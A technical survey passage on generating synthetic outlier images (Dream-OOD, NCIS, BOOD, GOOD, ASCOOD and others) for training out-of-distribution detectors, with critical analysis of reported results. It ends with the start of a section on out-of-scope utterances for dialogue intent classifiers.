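Du and colleagues compared Dream-OOD with four simpler ways to make outlier images using the same diffusion model. One added Gaussian noise to the class vectors, and another added noise trained to move away from ID features. A third averaged the vectors of two known classes. The last used the names of the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100. Each method produced the same number of images as Dream-OOD. The first row of the table gives the energy score of a classifier trained without outliers.

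| Source of the vector | ImageNet-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training outliers | 89.46 | 77.07 | 80.19 |
| Class vector plus Gaussian noise | 89.91 | 88.83 | 45.33 |
| Class vector plus trained noise | 91.45 | 87.72 | 48.05 |
| Average of two class vectors | 90.82 | 87.09 | 43.36 |
| Names of new classes | 87.84 | 85.87 | 49.89 |
| Dream-OOD | 92.02 | 90.15 | 40.31 |

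Dream-OOD did best in every column, but not by the "considerable margin" that Du and colleagues describe. On ImageNet-100, its AUROC was only 0.57 percentage points above that of trained noise, and its standard deviation across three runs was 0.4. On CIFAR-100, having some generated images mattered more than how the vector was chosen. Every kind of generated image raised AUROC by at least 8.8 points, while the best and worst kinds were 4.3 points apart.

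Equal steps in the vector don't produce equal changes in the image. Given a vector halfway between two class vectors, Stable Diffusion tended to draw one of the known classes rather than a blend or a new object. Gaussian noise produced either an ordinary member of the class or something unrelated, and trained noise produced only unrelated images. A vector in an empty region of the space therefore doesn't guarantee an unfamiliar picture.

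Images generated from new class names made detection on ImageNet-100 worse than training without any outliers. This is surprising, because the images are supposed to show things outside the known classes. Du and colleagues don't explain this result. They argue more generally that outliers near the boundary are the most useful, and a prompt for a new class usually produces a typical member of it. A typical pizza is far from the edge of the jellyfish class, so the classifier can learn to reject it without learning much about jellyfish.

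This can only be part of the answer, because ImageNet contains many closely related classes. Leopards are among the 100 known classes and jaguars among the other 900, so some of the generated images should have been very close to the boundary. Some may have been too close. If a prompt for a jaguar produces an animal that could pass for a leopard, the image is wrongly treated as an outlier. The risk is greater on CIFAR-100 if Du and colleagues used the same 900 names, since they include "orange", which is a known class there.

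The look of the images may also matter. In a related experiment, Du and colleagues generated extra training images of the known classes and noticed that generic prompts gave pictures centred on a single object and unlike the original photographs. A classifier could separate such pictures from ImageNet photographs by composition alone, and that cue would help little with real photographs of plants or landscapes. Dream-OOD uses the same generator, so its images probably share some of this look, but each starts from the feature of an individual training photograph and may keep more of that photograph's character. The ablation did not include a control trained on real photographs of the same 900 classes, which would show whether the problem lies in the classes or in the way Stable Diffusion draws them.

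### Captions in place of class names

A class name gives Stable Diffusion very little information about the training images. *FodFoM* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a description of each image, written by the captioning model BLIP-2. These captions are often too general. For example, BLIP-2 identifies a brambling only as a bird. FodFoM therefore puts "This is a photo of" and the class name in front of the caption, and passes the combined text to CLIP's text encoder.

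The text vectors of a class form a cluster with mean μ. FodFoM selects the vectors least similar to μ and moves each one farther out:

outlier vector = t + γ × (t − μ) / ‖t − μ‖

Here t is the text vector of one training image and γ is the length of the step. If t describes a speedboat on a trailer, the step exaggerates whatever makes this description unusual for a speedboat. Stable Diffusion then draws an image from the new vector. The step always leads away from the centre of the class, unlike the random noise in Dream-OOD, and the method doesn't require training an image encoder.

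Chen and colleagues check the result by measuring cosine similarity to μ. For the speedboat class, most of the new vectors were less similar to μ than the real ones. That is almost bound to happen when every step leads away from μ, and it doesn't show that the pictures no longer depict speedboats.

FodFoM makes a second kind of outlier without a diffusion model. GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text query, draws a box around the known object in a training image. A filter then blurs everything inside the box, leaving a background without a recognisable object. Chen and colleagues include these images because a classifier often mistakes an unfamiliar object against a familiar background for a known one. They skip images in which the box covers more than a set share of the picture, such as half, because too little background would remain. During training, the classifier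 learns to assign both kinds of outlier to an additional reject class.

### NCIS and the generator's own space

Dream-OOD trains its encoder to point its features towards the class vectors, but the training loss doesn't involve the diffusion model. A feature that is typical among the encoder's features could therefore make Stable Diffusion draw something odd, and an isolated feature could produce an ordinary picture. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid this mismatch by using Stable Diffusion to represent the images.

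For each training image, NCIS searches for the vector e that best helps the diffusion model remove noise from that image:

minimise the average of ‖ε − ε(xₜ, e)‖² over noise samples and values of t

The search starts at the vector for the class name and takes only three gradient steps, so e stays close to it. The resulting vectors mark the region from which Stable Diffusion would be likely to produce the training images. Finding them for CIFAR-100 took about 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

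NCIS then describes the shape of each class with the volume-preserving network mentioned in the previous section. The network looks for invariants, which are functions of e that stay close to zero for every image of a class. Suppose a class consists of the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which lie on the curve y = x². The map

(x, y) → (x, y − x²)

flattens the curve, so the second coordinate becomes zero for every point and is an invariant of the class. The map changes no areas, and adding x² back reverses it. The network combines many layers of this type with rotations, and volume preservation stops it from making everything zero by shrinking the whole space. To make an outlier, NCIS picks a point with an unusual invariant, such as (1, 0.8), and maps it back to (1, 1.8), just above the curve.

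In the flattened space, NCIS fits a Gaussian to each class and adds a small variance λ = 10⁻⁵ in every direction. It draws from this wider Gaussian, keeps the unlikely draws, and maps them back to vectors for the prompt. The added variance barely affects directions in which the class varies a lot, but it can exceed the original variance along an invariant, a direction in which the class barely varies. If an invariant has a variance of 10⁻⁷ among the training images, adding λ makes its standard deviation about ten times as large. Even a typical draw is then far from all the training data in that coordinate. In many dimensions, the added variance probably does more than the selection of unlikely draws to put the vectors outside the class.

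Lower values of λ give images closer to the known classes. Doorenbos and colleagues found that lowering λ improved detection down to about 10⁻⁶, below which performance declined. A random selection of outliers made with their chosen settings included a leopard-print boot for the leopard class and a hamster made of green clay. Dream-OOD's images for CIFAR-100 bore little resemblance to the classes they came from.

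On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 10.8% for NCIS and 40.3% for Dream-OOD. On ImageNet-100, it was 33.9% and 38.8%. Doorenbos and colleagues attribute the improvement to the quality of the outliers, since they kept Dream-OOD's training settings. Their own ablation on CIFAR-100, which used 6,400 generated images, points to another cause:

| Resizing of generated images | Sampler | Vectors | FPR95 |
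|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | NPOS | Dream-OOD encoder | 48.8 |
| Bilinear | NPOS | Dream-OOD encoder | 33.5 |
| Bilinear | Gaussian | Dream-OOD encoder | 29.5 |
| Bilinear | Gaussian | Diffusion model | 20.2 |
| Bilinear | Volume-preserving network | Diffusion model | 18.6 |
| Both at random | Volume-preserving network | Diffusion model | 12.8 |

CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so the generated images must be shrunk before the classifier can use them. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels, which leaves jagged edges, while bilinear resizing averages neighbouring ones. The first two rows use the same vectors and sampler, but changing the resizing method lowered FPR95 by 15.3 points. Later, choosing between the two methods at random lowered it by another 5.8. The two resizing changes account for 21.1 of the 36.0 points between the first row and the last. Using the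 diffusion model's own vectors accounts for 9.3, and the network that can follow curved shapes accounts for only 1.6.

Doorenbos and colleagues saw the largest losses when training and test images were resized differently. They conclude that OOD detectors depend more on low-level image statistics than on what an image shows. NCIS still beats Dream-OOD's vectors and sampler by 14.9 points when both use bilinear resizing, but the headline comparison on CIFAR-100 overstates how good NCIS's outliers are.

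Keeping the generator frozen also limits the method. Doorenbos and colleagues expect the method to work poorly in domains such as medical imaging, where Stable Diffusion can't generate realistic images, and suggest using a diffusion model trained for the domain.

### BOOD and the decision boundary

A low-density region need not lie near the boundary between two classes. *BOOD*, by Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, keeps Dream-OOD's image encoder but replaces random noise with steps towards that boundary. The classifier in this case assigns each feature to the class whose name vector it resembles most. BOOD makes its outliers in four stages:

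1. Move every training feature in the direction that increases its classification loss, and count the steps until the predicted class changes.
2. Select the 5% of features that need the fewest steps.
3. Move each selected feature until its predicted class changes, then take two more steps.
4. Put the result into the prompt and generate an image, as in Dream-OOD.

Each step adds or subtracts 0.015 in every coordinate, depending on the sign of the gradient. For a feature of length 1 with 768 coordinates, one step has a length of 0.42, so the two extra steps can move the feature by 0.83. Dream-OOD's noise typically has the same length if 0.03 is a standard deviation. BOOD's outliers are therefore not necessarily much closer to the data than Dream-OOD's, and the main difference is the direction in which the feature moves.

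Crossing this boundary moves a feature from one known class's region into another's, because the classifier has no region for anything else. BOOD relies on the area around the boundary being sparse enough for the diffusion model to produce an image that belongs to neither class. Liao and colleagues tried zero to five extra steps and found that two worked best. With more steps, some images were ordinary members of the neighbouring class.

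On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 40.31% for Dream-OOD to 10.67% for BOOD, and AUROC rose from 90.15% to 97.42%. The gain on ImageNet-100 was much smaller, with FPR95 falling from 38.76% to 35.37% and AUROC rising from 92.02% to 92.44%. The results for BOOD and NCIS on CIFAR-100 differ by less than the standard deviation of either, and NCIS did slightly better on ImageNet-100. Both methods improved far more on CIFAR-100, where the images are tiny and resizing matters most. Resizing may therefore have contributed to BOOD's gain as well, although the comparison with Dream-OOD doesn't isolate its effect.

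An ablation on CIFAR-100 tested the first two stages and the third separately:

| How BOOD made the vector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Selected features, not moved | 99.61 | 7.83 |
| Random features, moved across the boundary | 44.26 | 89.79 |
| Selected features, moved across the boundary | 10.67 | 97.42 |

An AUROC of 7.83% means the detector usually ranked ID images as less familiar than OOD images. Presumably the whole set of generated images looked like the known classes, so training on them as outliers taught the classifier to reject those classes.

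The 34-point gap in FPR95 between the other two rows is harder to explain, because in both cases the features end up two steps beyond the decision boundary. Liao and colleagues say that features near the boundary are better candidates because they are more sensitive to small changes. One possible reason is that a feature from the middle of a class has to travel farther, and each step may take it towards vectors that Stable Diffusion can't turn into a sensible picture. They also warn that the classifier can be wrong about unfamiliar features, in which case a changed prediction doesn't reliably show where the boundary is.

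### GOOD and guidance during sampling

All these methods choose a vector first, then let Stable Diffusion generate an image from it without further control. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *GOOD* that small changes to the vector have unpredictable effects on the image, and mostly alter the subject without changing the style or setting. GOOD instead uses an ordinary prompt for a known class and steers the image while it is being generated.

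At each denoising step, the sampler estimates the clean image from the noisy one and passes this estimate to a classifier already trained on the ID data. It then computes which change would make the image less familiar to the classifier, and moves the image slightly in that direction. GOOD measures unfamiliarity in two ways. Image-level guidance raises the classifier's energy score, and feature-level guidance raises the k-NN distance of the feature that the classifier extracts from the image.

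For each measure G, the sampler adds two corrections:

- ρ times the gradient of G with respect to the noisy image, which takes into account how the diffusion model would respond to a change in it.
- μ times the gradient of G with respect to the estimated clean image.

Small values of ρ and μ give images that are hard to tell from ID data, and large ones give images that are too easy to reject. Gao and colleagues therefore combine images from 25 pairs of values instead of looking for one best setting.

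This guidance, like a direct search over pixels, could produce adversarial examples instead of unfamiliar objects. GOOD makes this less likely because the diffusion model keeps moving the image back towards natural pictures after each correction, and the guidance averages the classifier's response over slightly noisy copies of the image. In pictures generated from the prompt for a hen, Gao and colleagues saw changes to the comb, feathers and claws, which suggests that the guidance affects the object itself. They also show that the images have higher energy than ID images, but this is weaker evidence because the guidance is designed to raise energy.

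GOOD is "training-free" only in how it generates images. Gao and colleagues still fine-tuned the classifier for 50 epochs on ImageNet-100, using 12,500 images from image-level guidance and 10,500 from feature-level guidance. They also introduced a new test-time score, which makes a large difference to the results.

| Method on ImageNet-100 | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 38.76 | 92.02 |
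| BOOD | 35.37 | 92.44 |
| NCIS | 33.89 | 93.32 |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.82 | 92.81 |
| GOOD, new score | 17.68 | 96.30 |

The energy-score row is the fairest comparison of the images. There, GOOD has the lowest FPR95 of the four methods but a slightly lower AUROC than NCIS. FPR95 was 32.2% with image-level guidance alone and 32.9% with feature-level guidance alone, so either one gives most of the benefit by itself.

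The new score is a weighted average of k-NN distance and energy:

score = w × k-NN distance + (1 − w) × energy, where w = 1 − exp(−a × KL)

Here a is a constant, and KL measures how much the k-NN distances of the whole test set differ from those of held-out ID images. If the two sets of distances are alike, w is close to zero and the score relies on energy. A larger difference shifts the weight to k-NN distance. The detector therefore needs many test inputs, including the unfamiliar ones, before it can score the first. A deployed system could estimate w from recent inputs, but the result would depend on how many of them were unfamiliar. Some of the gain also does not come from generated images. On textures, an ordinary classifier had an FPR95 of 12.9% with k-NN distance, compared with 63.8% with energy.

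Gao and colleagues tested generators at two resolutions on CIFAR-100. The average FPR95 was 25.7% with images generated at 512 by 512 pixels and 19.5% with images generated at 128 by 128. Gao and colleagues suggest that a smaller generator suits low-resolution data and loses less information when the images are shrunk, which agrees with the effect of resizing in NCIS. Both figures are well above the 10.8% and 10.7% reported for NCIS and BOOD, which their CIFAR-100 comparison omits.

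### Controlling likelihood directly

None of these methods specifies how unlikely its images should be. *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (Mukherjee, Milne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sampler that takes the size of the drop in log-likelihood as an input. It samples from a distribution in which low-likelihood images are more common than in the original data, while images of equal likelihood keep the same relative frequency. The Radon–Nikodym derivative in the title is the ratio of the new density q(x) to the original density p(x).

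The method uses the fact that a diffusion model's noise prediction also estimates the score, which here means the gradient of log p(x). This gradient points in the direction in which images become more likely. In the version that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, the new gradient is simply a scaled copy of the old one:

gradient of log q(x) = (1 + c) × gradient of log p(x)

with c a constant between −1 and 0. This corresponds to a density proportional to p(x) raised to the power 1 + c, which is flatter than the original. For a standard Gaussian, c = −0.5 doubles the variance. A trained diffusion model needs no retraining, because the sampler only weakens the pull towards likely images. To make sampling practical, Mukherjee and colleagues multiply c by e⁻ᵗ, so the change is negligible at the noisy start and strongest near the finished image. This is an approximation, since the exact correction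 at each step would be too expensive to compute.

The first test of the sampler used a mixture of two Gaussians, whose score can be calculated exactly. In one dimension, the samples moved to the outer tails and into the gap between the two peaks. The log-likelihood fell by close to the requested amount. For a target of 0.5, the drop was between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the number of dimensions.

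On CIFAR-10, the control was less accurate. Targets of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 produced drops of about 71, 123, 179, 263 and 342, so the sampler always overshot, by between 19% and 42%. Even the largest target weakens the score by at most 14%, since the formula gives a 1 + c of about 0.86 for an image of 3,072 numbers.

Mukherjee and colleagues did not train an OOD detector on these samples. They wanted rare but valid cases for stress-testing, so they count it as a success that the images still looked like CIFAR-10 at moderate strengths. Using such images as outliers to train a classifier could mislabel valid examples, such as a frog in an unusual pose against a cluttered background.

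## Can the training images themselves be altered into outliers?

Destroying the frog in a training photograph while keeping the leaves, lighting and camera grain produces an image that belongs to no known class but still resembles the training data. This method doesn't need a generator pretrained on billions of images, and it preserves the photograph's resolution and composition. A classifier therefore can't reject the altered image by the resizing traces that affected the diffusion methods, although the alteration can leave other traces, such as noise or sharp edges.

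Some methods transform the whole image, for example by rotating it. Others blend images of two classes or alter only the part that shows the object.

### Rotated copies as negatives

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, used strongly transformed images as outliers in contrastive learning, a kind of training that needs no class labels. It makes two mildly altered copies of each image in a batch, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar vectors and every other image a different one. For one copy, the loss is

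−log [ exp(s₊ / τ) / (exp(s₊ / τ) + Σ exp(s₋ / τ)) ]

where s₊ is its cosine similarity to the other copy, s₋ its similarity to each remaining image, and τ a temperature.

Earlier work had found that including rotation among the mild alterations sometimes made the features worse for classification. CSI instead puts rotated versions among the images that the network must push away. Suppose τ is 0.5, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its copy, 0.9 to its rotated version and 0.1 to one other image. Including the rotated version raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.79. The loss then falls to 0.34 if the network reduces the image's similarity to its rotated version to 0.1. A second loss trains a small classifier to predict which transformation was applied to each image.

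Tack and colleagues regard the rotated images as OOD relative to the originals, but the loss treats both groups alike. It pulls the two copies of each rotated image together, as it does for the originals, and never labels the rotated images as unknown. The benefit presumably comes from features that reveal orientation, such as the position of a car's wheels, which an unfamiliar object may lack.

At test time, CSI finds the training image most similar to the input and multiplies the similarity by the length of the input's vector, because contrastive training tends to lengthen the vectors of ID images. It repeats this for each rotation, comparing the rotated input with training images rotated the same way, and sums the results. The final score also reflects how clearly the network recognises each rotation.

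In the main test, the network trained on a single class, and all the other classes counted as OOD. Its AUROC averaged 94.3% over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, compared with 89.8% for the same type of network trained only to predict rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into larger groups, the figures were 89.6% and 79.8%.

### When a transformation keeps the class

Rotation makes a car look wrong, but it leaves oranges, tree bark, cells under a microscope and fields seen from a satellite looking normal. For such images, CSI trains the network to separate pictures it cannot tell apart. With four equally common rotations, the transformation classifier can do no better than chance, which gives a loss of log 4, or 1.39. A method that labelled the rotated oranges as unknown would do more damage, because it would train the classifier to be less confident about real oranges.

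Even within CIFAR-10, rotation seems to be more useful for some classes than others. A network trained only to predict rotations had an AUROC of 94.3% on cars and 95.1% on horses, but 78.3% on planes and 80.8% on cats. This may be partly because planes in flight and cats lying down appear at many angles. Cats may also be a hard class, since CSI had its lowest AUROC on them, at 86.4%.

Tack and colleagues choose transformations by a measure they call OOD-ness. They train an ordinary contrastive network, use it as an OOD detector and compute its AUROC for separating original images from transformed ones. A value near 50% means that the detector can barely tell them apart. Transformations with higher values gave better detectors. An operation that turned every image into noise would also score high, so they also require the transformed images to remain meaningful, which leaves part of the choice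 to human judgement.

An average can also hide the images for which rotation works poorly. If a fifth of the images show round objects and have an AUROC of 50%, while the rest have 90%, the overall AUROC is 82%, and rotation looks like a good choice for all of them.

### Blends of two classes

Blending examples from two classes can produce an example of a third. Suppose three classes lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. The midpoint of the outer two is 0, a typical member of the middle class. Labelling it as an outlier creates a mistaken outlier, an example from a known class that trains the classifier to be less confident about that class.

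Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, give this as a reason not to blend pixels, which also worked badly in the ablation of VOS. Their method, PROSER, blends images inside the network:

1. Run a batch of images through the first layers.
2. Pair the resulting hidden vectors at random, skipping pairs from the same class.
3. Blend each pair as λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
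4. Run the blends through the remaining layers and train the classifier to assign them to an extra "unknown" class.

This takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Hidden vectors can collide with a third class just as pixels can, because no step checks for it. But the network can rearrange hidden vectors, while pixels are fixed. In the example, it could move the middle class to (0, 1) and leave the outer ones at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The midpoint of the outer classes, (0, 0), would then be one unit from every class. Training encourages this move because the gradient from a mistaken outlier also reaches the first layers.

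A λ near 0 or 1 is a separate risk, because the blended image is then almost an ordinary member of one class. If λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, one blend in ten takes at least 95% from a single image.

PROSER also uses ID images to train the unknown class. For each image, it hides the correct class and treats "unknown" as the right answer among those that remain, so "unknown" should get the second-largest logit. An unknown logit of 4 would satisfy this for an image with known logits of 8, 2 and 1, and would reject an input with known logits of 3, 2 and 1. Zhou and colleagues describe the unknown logit as a threshold that adapts to each input, and they use held-out ID images to put it on the same scale as the other logits. Since the blends lie between known classes, they should best represent a new class that combines traits of two old ones.

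### Pixels that identify the class

Blending whole images disturbs the background along with the object. ASCOOD, which Regmi introduced in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* at the CVPR conference in 2026, disturbs mainly the object. Regmi divides an image into invariant features, which identify the class, and environmental features, such as the background. Two earlier methods, Kirby and BackMix, remove the object and use inpainting to fill the gap. ASCOOD finds the relevant pixels from the classifier it is training:

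1. Compute G, the derivative of the correct class's logit with respect to each pixel value.
2. Keep the largest derivatives by magnitude, usually the top 10%, and set the others to zero.
3. Add α times the result to the image.

For example, an image might have one object pixel and one background pixel, both at 0.5, with logit derivatives of 3 and 0.1. With α = 0.3 and no masking, the pixels become 1.4 and 0.53. The object pixel leaves the valid range from 0 to 1, while the background pixel hardly changes. If the logit is linear, it rises by 0.3 × (3² + 0.1²), or about 2.7.

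The altered image thus looks less like its class to a person, while the network's confidence in the label rises. Regmi argues that this makes it a challenging outlier. Subtracting the gradient damages the object similarly but lowers the logit, so the network is already less confident in the label and learns less from the image. When the known classes were car models and the test images showed other car models, FPR95 was 40.8% with addition and 60.2% with subtraction. On aircraft, FPR95 hardly differed, but AUROC was 89.8% with addition and 83.6% with subtraction.

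The gradient shows what the classifier relies on, which may not be the object. If a network recognised waterbirds by the water, its largest derivatives would be on the water, and the method would destroy the background and keep the bird. Regmi's example pictures from late in training do show altered birds. According to the supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, the gradient is less reliable early in training, so for this dataset α starts at 300, which gives crude outliers, and falls to 30.

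For cars and aircraft, α is only 0.1. Regmi's argument requires α to be large enough to destroy the object, and on the bird dataset even α = 1 left the outliers overlapping with ID images in feature space. These values are not directly comparable because gradients differ in scale between networks, but the car and aircraft outliers may be nearly intact images. Training on them would then teach the network to lower its confidence when an image moves further in the direction that raises its own class's logit, which is a different mechanism from training on images without an object.

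### The training objective

Like the GAN method of Lee and colleagues, ASCOOD adds a penalty for confident predictions on outliers, weighted by λ, to the classification loss. The paper writes this penalty as KL(P ‖ U), but the gradient it gives, pₖ − 1/K, is that of KL(U ‖ P). An earlier version of the paper, *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), has the same mismatch. With two classes and a confidence of 0.99, the gradient for the top logit is 0.49 under KL(U ‖ P) and 0.045 under KL(P ‖ U). The printed formula would therefore barely correct the most overconfident predictions, which most need correcting.

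The network also standardises each feature vector before the final layer. It subtracts the mean of the vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by a constant σ, usually 0.5. For m features, the result always has length σ√(m − 1), which is about 11.3 when m = 512 and σ = 0.5, so the network can't raise its confidence just by producing longer vectors.

Much of the result comes from standardising the features. With the same kind of outlier, FPR95 on cars was 54.9% with raw features, 51.9% with features scaled to length 1 and 40.8% with standardised features. On aircraft, the figures were 55.2%, 54.3% and 47.9%.

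### Familiar backgrounds and similar objects

Regmi tested three kinds of unfamiliar image. In the conventional tests, both the object and its surroundings are new. In the spurious-correlation tests, the images keep surroundings that the classifier may have learned to associate with a class. The Waterbirds dataset consists of land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the bird, and the OOD images are landscapes with no bird. In CelebA, the classifier predicts whether a person has grey hair. Most of the grey-haired people are men, and the OOD images show bald men. The fine-grained tests hold out 10 of 100 aircraft types and 46 of 196 car models.

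The table gives FPR95. MixOE blends ID images with real outliers.

| Training | Aircraft | Cars | Waterbirds | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax score | 63.8 | 58.2 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 29.9 | 57.5 |
| Rotation prediction | 62.0 | 61.9 | 42.1 | 52.7 | 12.8 | 35.6 |
| VOS | 57.3 | 63.2 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 38.1 | 53.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 56.8 | 60.3 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 19.5 | 46.8 |
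| MixOE | 70.6 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 77.5 | 52.1 | 68.8 |
| ASCOOD | 47.9 | 40.8 | 11.4 | 42.6 | 7.7 | 29.9 |

ASCOOD has the lowest FPR95 on every dataset. Its classification accuracy is at most about 0.6 percentage points below that of ordinary training, and slightly higher on aircraft and cars. Excluding tests where outlier exposure failed completely, ASCOOD's largest gain over it is on Waterbirds. Those test images are close to an ideal case for ASCOOD, because they show landscapes without birds, which is almost exactly what it is designed to generate. The real outliers used for Waterbirds and CelebA were photographs of cars, which have little in common with empty lakes or bald men, so a better collection might have narrowed the gap.

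Part of ASCOOD's advantage comes from its test-time score, which is stronger than the softmax maximum and varies by dataset. With the softmax score, its FPR95 on Waterbirds was 24.1%, far below the 60.4% of ordinary training. On CelebA the gap was much smaller, 49.6% against 56.0%. On aircraft, the post-hoc score GEN reached an FPR95 of 50.8% without retraining, which is within the variation between ASCOOD's runs, though ASCOOD's AUROC was 3.3 points higher.

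The rows for rotation and blending show that a method's success depends strongly on the type of novelty. Rotation prediction cut FPR95 by 22 points on CIFAR-100 but was slightly worse than ordinary training on cars, probably because new car models have their wheels in the same place as the known ones. Blending the real outliers with ID images made outlier exposure far better on cars, where the test images resemble the known classes, but far worse on both CIFAR datasets.

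On ImageNet-100, the main paper reports an FPR95 of 23.1% for ASCOOD and 36.0% for Dream-OOD. The supplement adds NPOS, which does better than both at 16.8%.

### A different recipe for each dataset

ASCOOD alters training images differently depending on the dataset. Regmi added the gradient to the images for aircraft, cars, Waterbirds and ImageNet-100, added Gaussian noise for CelebA, and shuffled pixels for the CIFAR datasets. He shuffled the pixels with the largest gradients on CIFAR-100 and randomly chosen pixels on CIFAR-10.

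The supplement compares these operations on four datasets. The table gives the lowest FPR95 among the settings tried for each one.

| Operation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all pixels | 10.0 | 36.6 | 45.2 | 62.1 |
| Shuffle some pixels at random | 7.7 | 34.2 | 19.5 | 52.8 |
| Shuffle the pixels that identify the class | 7.8 | 29.9 | 13.2 | 47.3 |
| Add the gradient | 9.3 | 39.2 | 11.4 | 46.6 |
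| Add Gaussian noise | 8.6 | 42.6 | 36.5 | 42.6 |

Shuffling all of an image's pixels destroys both the object and the background, yet the resulting outliers work almost as well as the best ones on CIFAR-10, and better than those from the gradient method on CIFAR-100. On Waterbirds, however, preserving the background lowers FPR95 by more than 30 points. Preserving it therefore seems to matter mainly when the unfamiliar images have the same kinds of background as the training images.

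Regmi suggests that the gradient works less well on CIFAR-100 because the classifier there is only about 77% accurate, which makes it a poor guide to the important pixels. Another possible explanation for CelebA is that shuffling the pixels of grey hair leaves them grey and so preserves the feature that defines the class, just as rotating an image of an orange does.

None of these methods requires outlier images for training, but they use other information. CSI needs someone to propose suitable transformations. Regmi started from a pretrained network for every dataset except the two CIFAR sets, and the network for the birds, faces, cars and aircraft was pretrained on ImageNet. He also tuned the settings of the test-time scores on validation sets of real outliers. An engineer without such a set would have to guess which recipe and score to use, and the table shows that a wrong guess can make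 detection much worse. The weight λ also needs careful tuning, since raising it from 1 to 10 reduced the AUROC on cars to chance.

### Outliers from the background

*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the background without altering the image. A convolutional network computes a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, and averages them into a single feature vector for classification. The method instead passes each regional vector through the final layer separately, and treats a region as background if the resulting probability of the image's correct class is below a threshold δ.

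The threshold is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred, which is chance level in both cases. The method therefore selects regions where the network favours some other class. Most of these are probably background, but part of a leopard that the network mistakes for another animal would also be selected.

Ye and colleagues don't train the network to give uniform predictions for these regions. They fine-tune an already trained classifier with an extra loss that shortens the selected vectors:

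mean of max(‖z‖ − μ, 0) over background vectors

With μ = 3, a vector of length 5 has a loss of 2, and one of length 2 has a loss of 0. If every region of an unfamiliar scene produces a vector no longer than μ, the average of those vectors can't be longer than μ either. Short features usually give small logits and high energy, so the detector can recognise the scene as OOD. Each vector comes from a real image, so the loss also trains the backbone, which the outliers in VOS can't do directly.

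The following results use ResNet-34 for the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, averaged over the OOD test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 26.7 / 93.2 | 69.4 / 83.6 | 59.9 / 88.2 |
| CSI | 37.6 / 91.4 | 70.6 / 83.6 | 56.1 / 86.5 |
| VOS | 27.0 / 94.0 | 80.5 / 79.0 | 57.9 / 88.1 |
| NPOS | 18.7 / 96.3 | 45.8 / 88.3 | 36.1 / 92.2 |
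| Background features, energy score | 15.8 / 97.3 | 35.2 / 92.1 | 33.4 / 93.7 |

With the same score, fine-tuning on background features roughly halved FPR95 on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by 26 points on ImageNet-100. CSI did very well when it learned a single class but gave almost no benefit with many labelled classes. The absolute figures depend heavily on the setup. For example, in Regmi's tests, which used a different network and different OOD images, NPOS had an FPR95 of 16.8% on ImageNet-100.

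Background outliers should help most with scenes that share their surroundings with the known classes. The results on ImageNet-100 partly support this. Both rows below show FPR95 with ReAct, a post-hoc method that clips unusually large activations.

| Network | Plants | SUN scenes | Places scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.6 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 50.9 |
| After fine-tuning on background features | 34.6 | 25.9 | 36.8 | 30.0 |

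FPR95 fell by 22 points on SUN, by about as much on textures, and by 10 points on Places. Textures improved even though close-ups of fabric or stone have little in common with the background of an animal photograph. Ye and colleagues consider textures a weakness of the method, because SSD+, a contrastive method, reached 8.0% there. Plants became slightly harder to detect, even though branches and flowers are the paper's example of a shared background. One possible reason is that a plant photograph often centres on a single flower, which may look more like an object than background to the network.

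## How are out-of-scope sentences generated for text classifiers?

Changing part of a sentence may produce nonsense, a new request or the same request in other words, whereas blurring part of a photograph always produces another picture. Researchers have developed most text methods for dialogue systems, such as phone assistants and customer-service chatbots. These systems rely on intent detection, which classifies each utterance (whatever the user types or says) by what the user wants. A bank's chatbot might have separate intents for reporting a lost card and checking a balance. An out-of-scope utterance matches none of the supported intents. If the system recognises such an utterance, it can pass the customer to a member of staff. Otherwise it may carry out the wrong command.

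*Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) describes collecting out-of-scope utterances on a large scale as difficult and expensive, because no sample can cover everything users might ask for. Many out-of-scope requests also resemble supported ones, since users don't know exactly what a system can do. For example, the owner of a phone without Bluetooth may ask it to turn Bluetooth on, using the same wording that works for its other functions. A company can search its logs for such requests, but someone has to read and label them, and a new system has no logs. The labels also go out of date whenever the company adds a feature.

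### One word can change the intent

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the new sentence is out of scope. Suppose a customer writes "I've lost my bank card" to a bank. Replacing "lost" with "misplaced" keeps the intent, so it would be a mistake to label the new sentence an outlier. Replacing "bank" with "library" also changes only one word, but the bank can't help with a lost library card.

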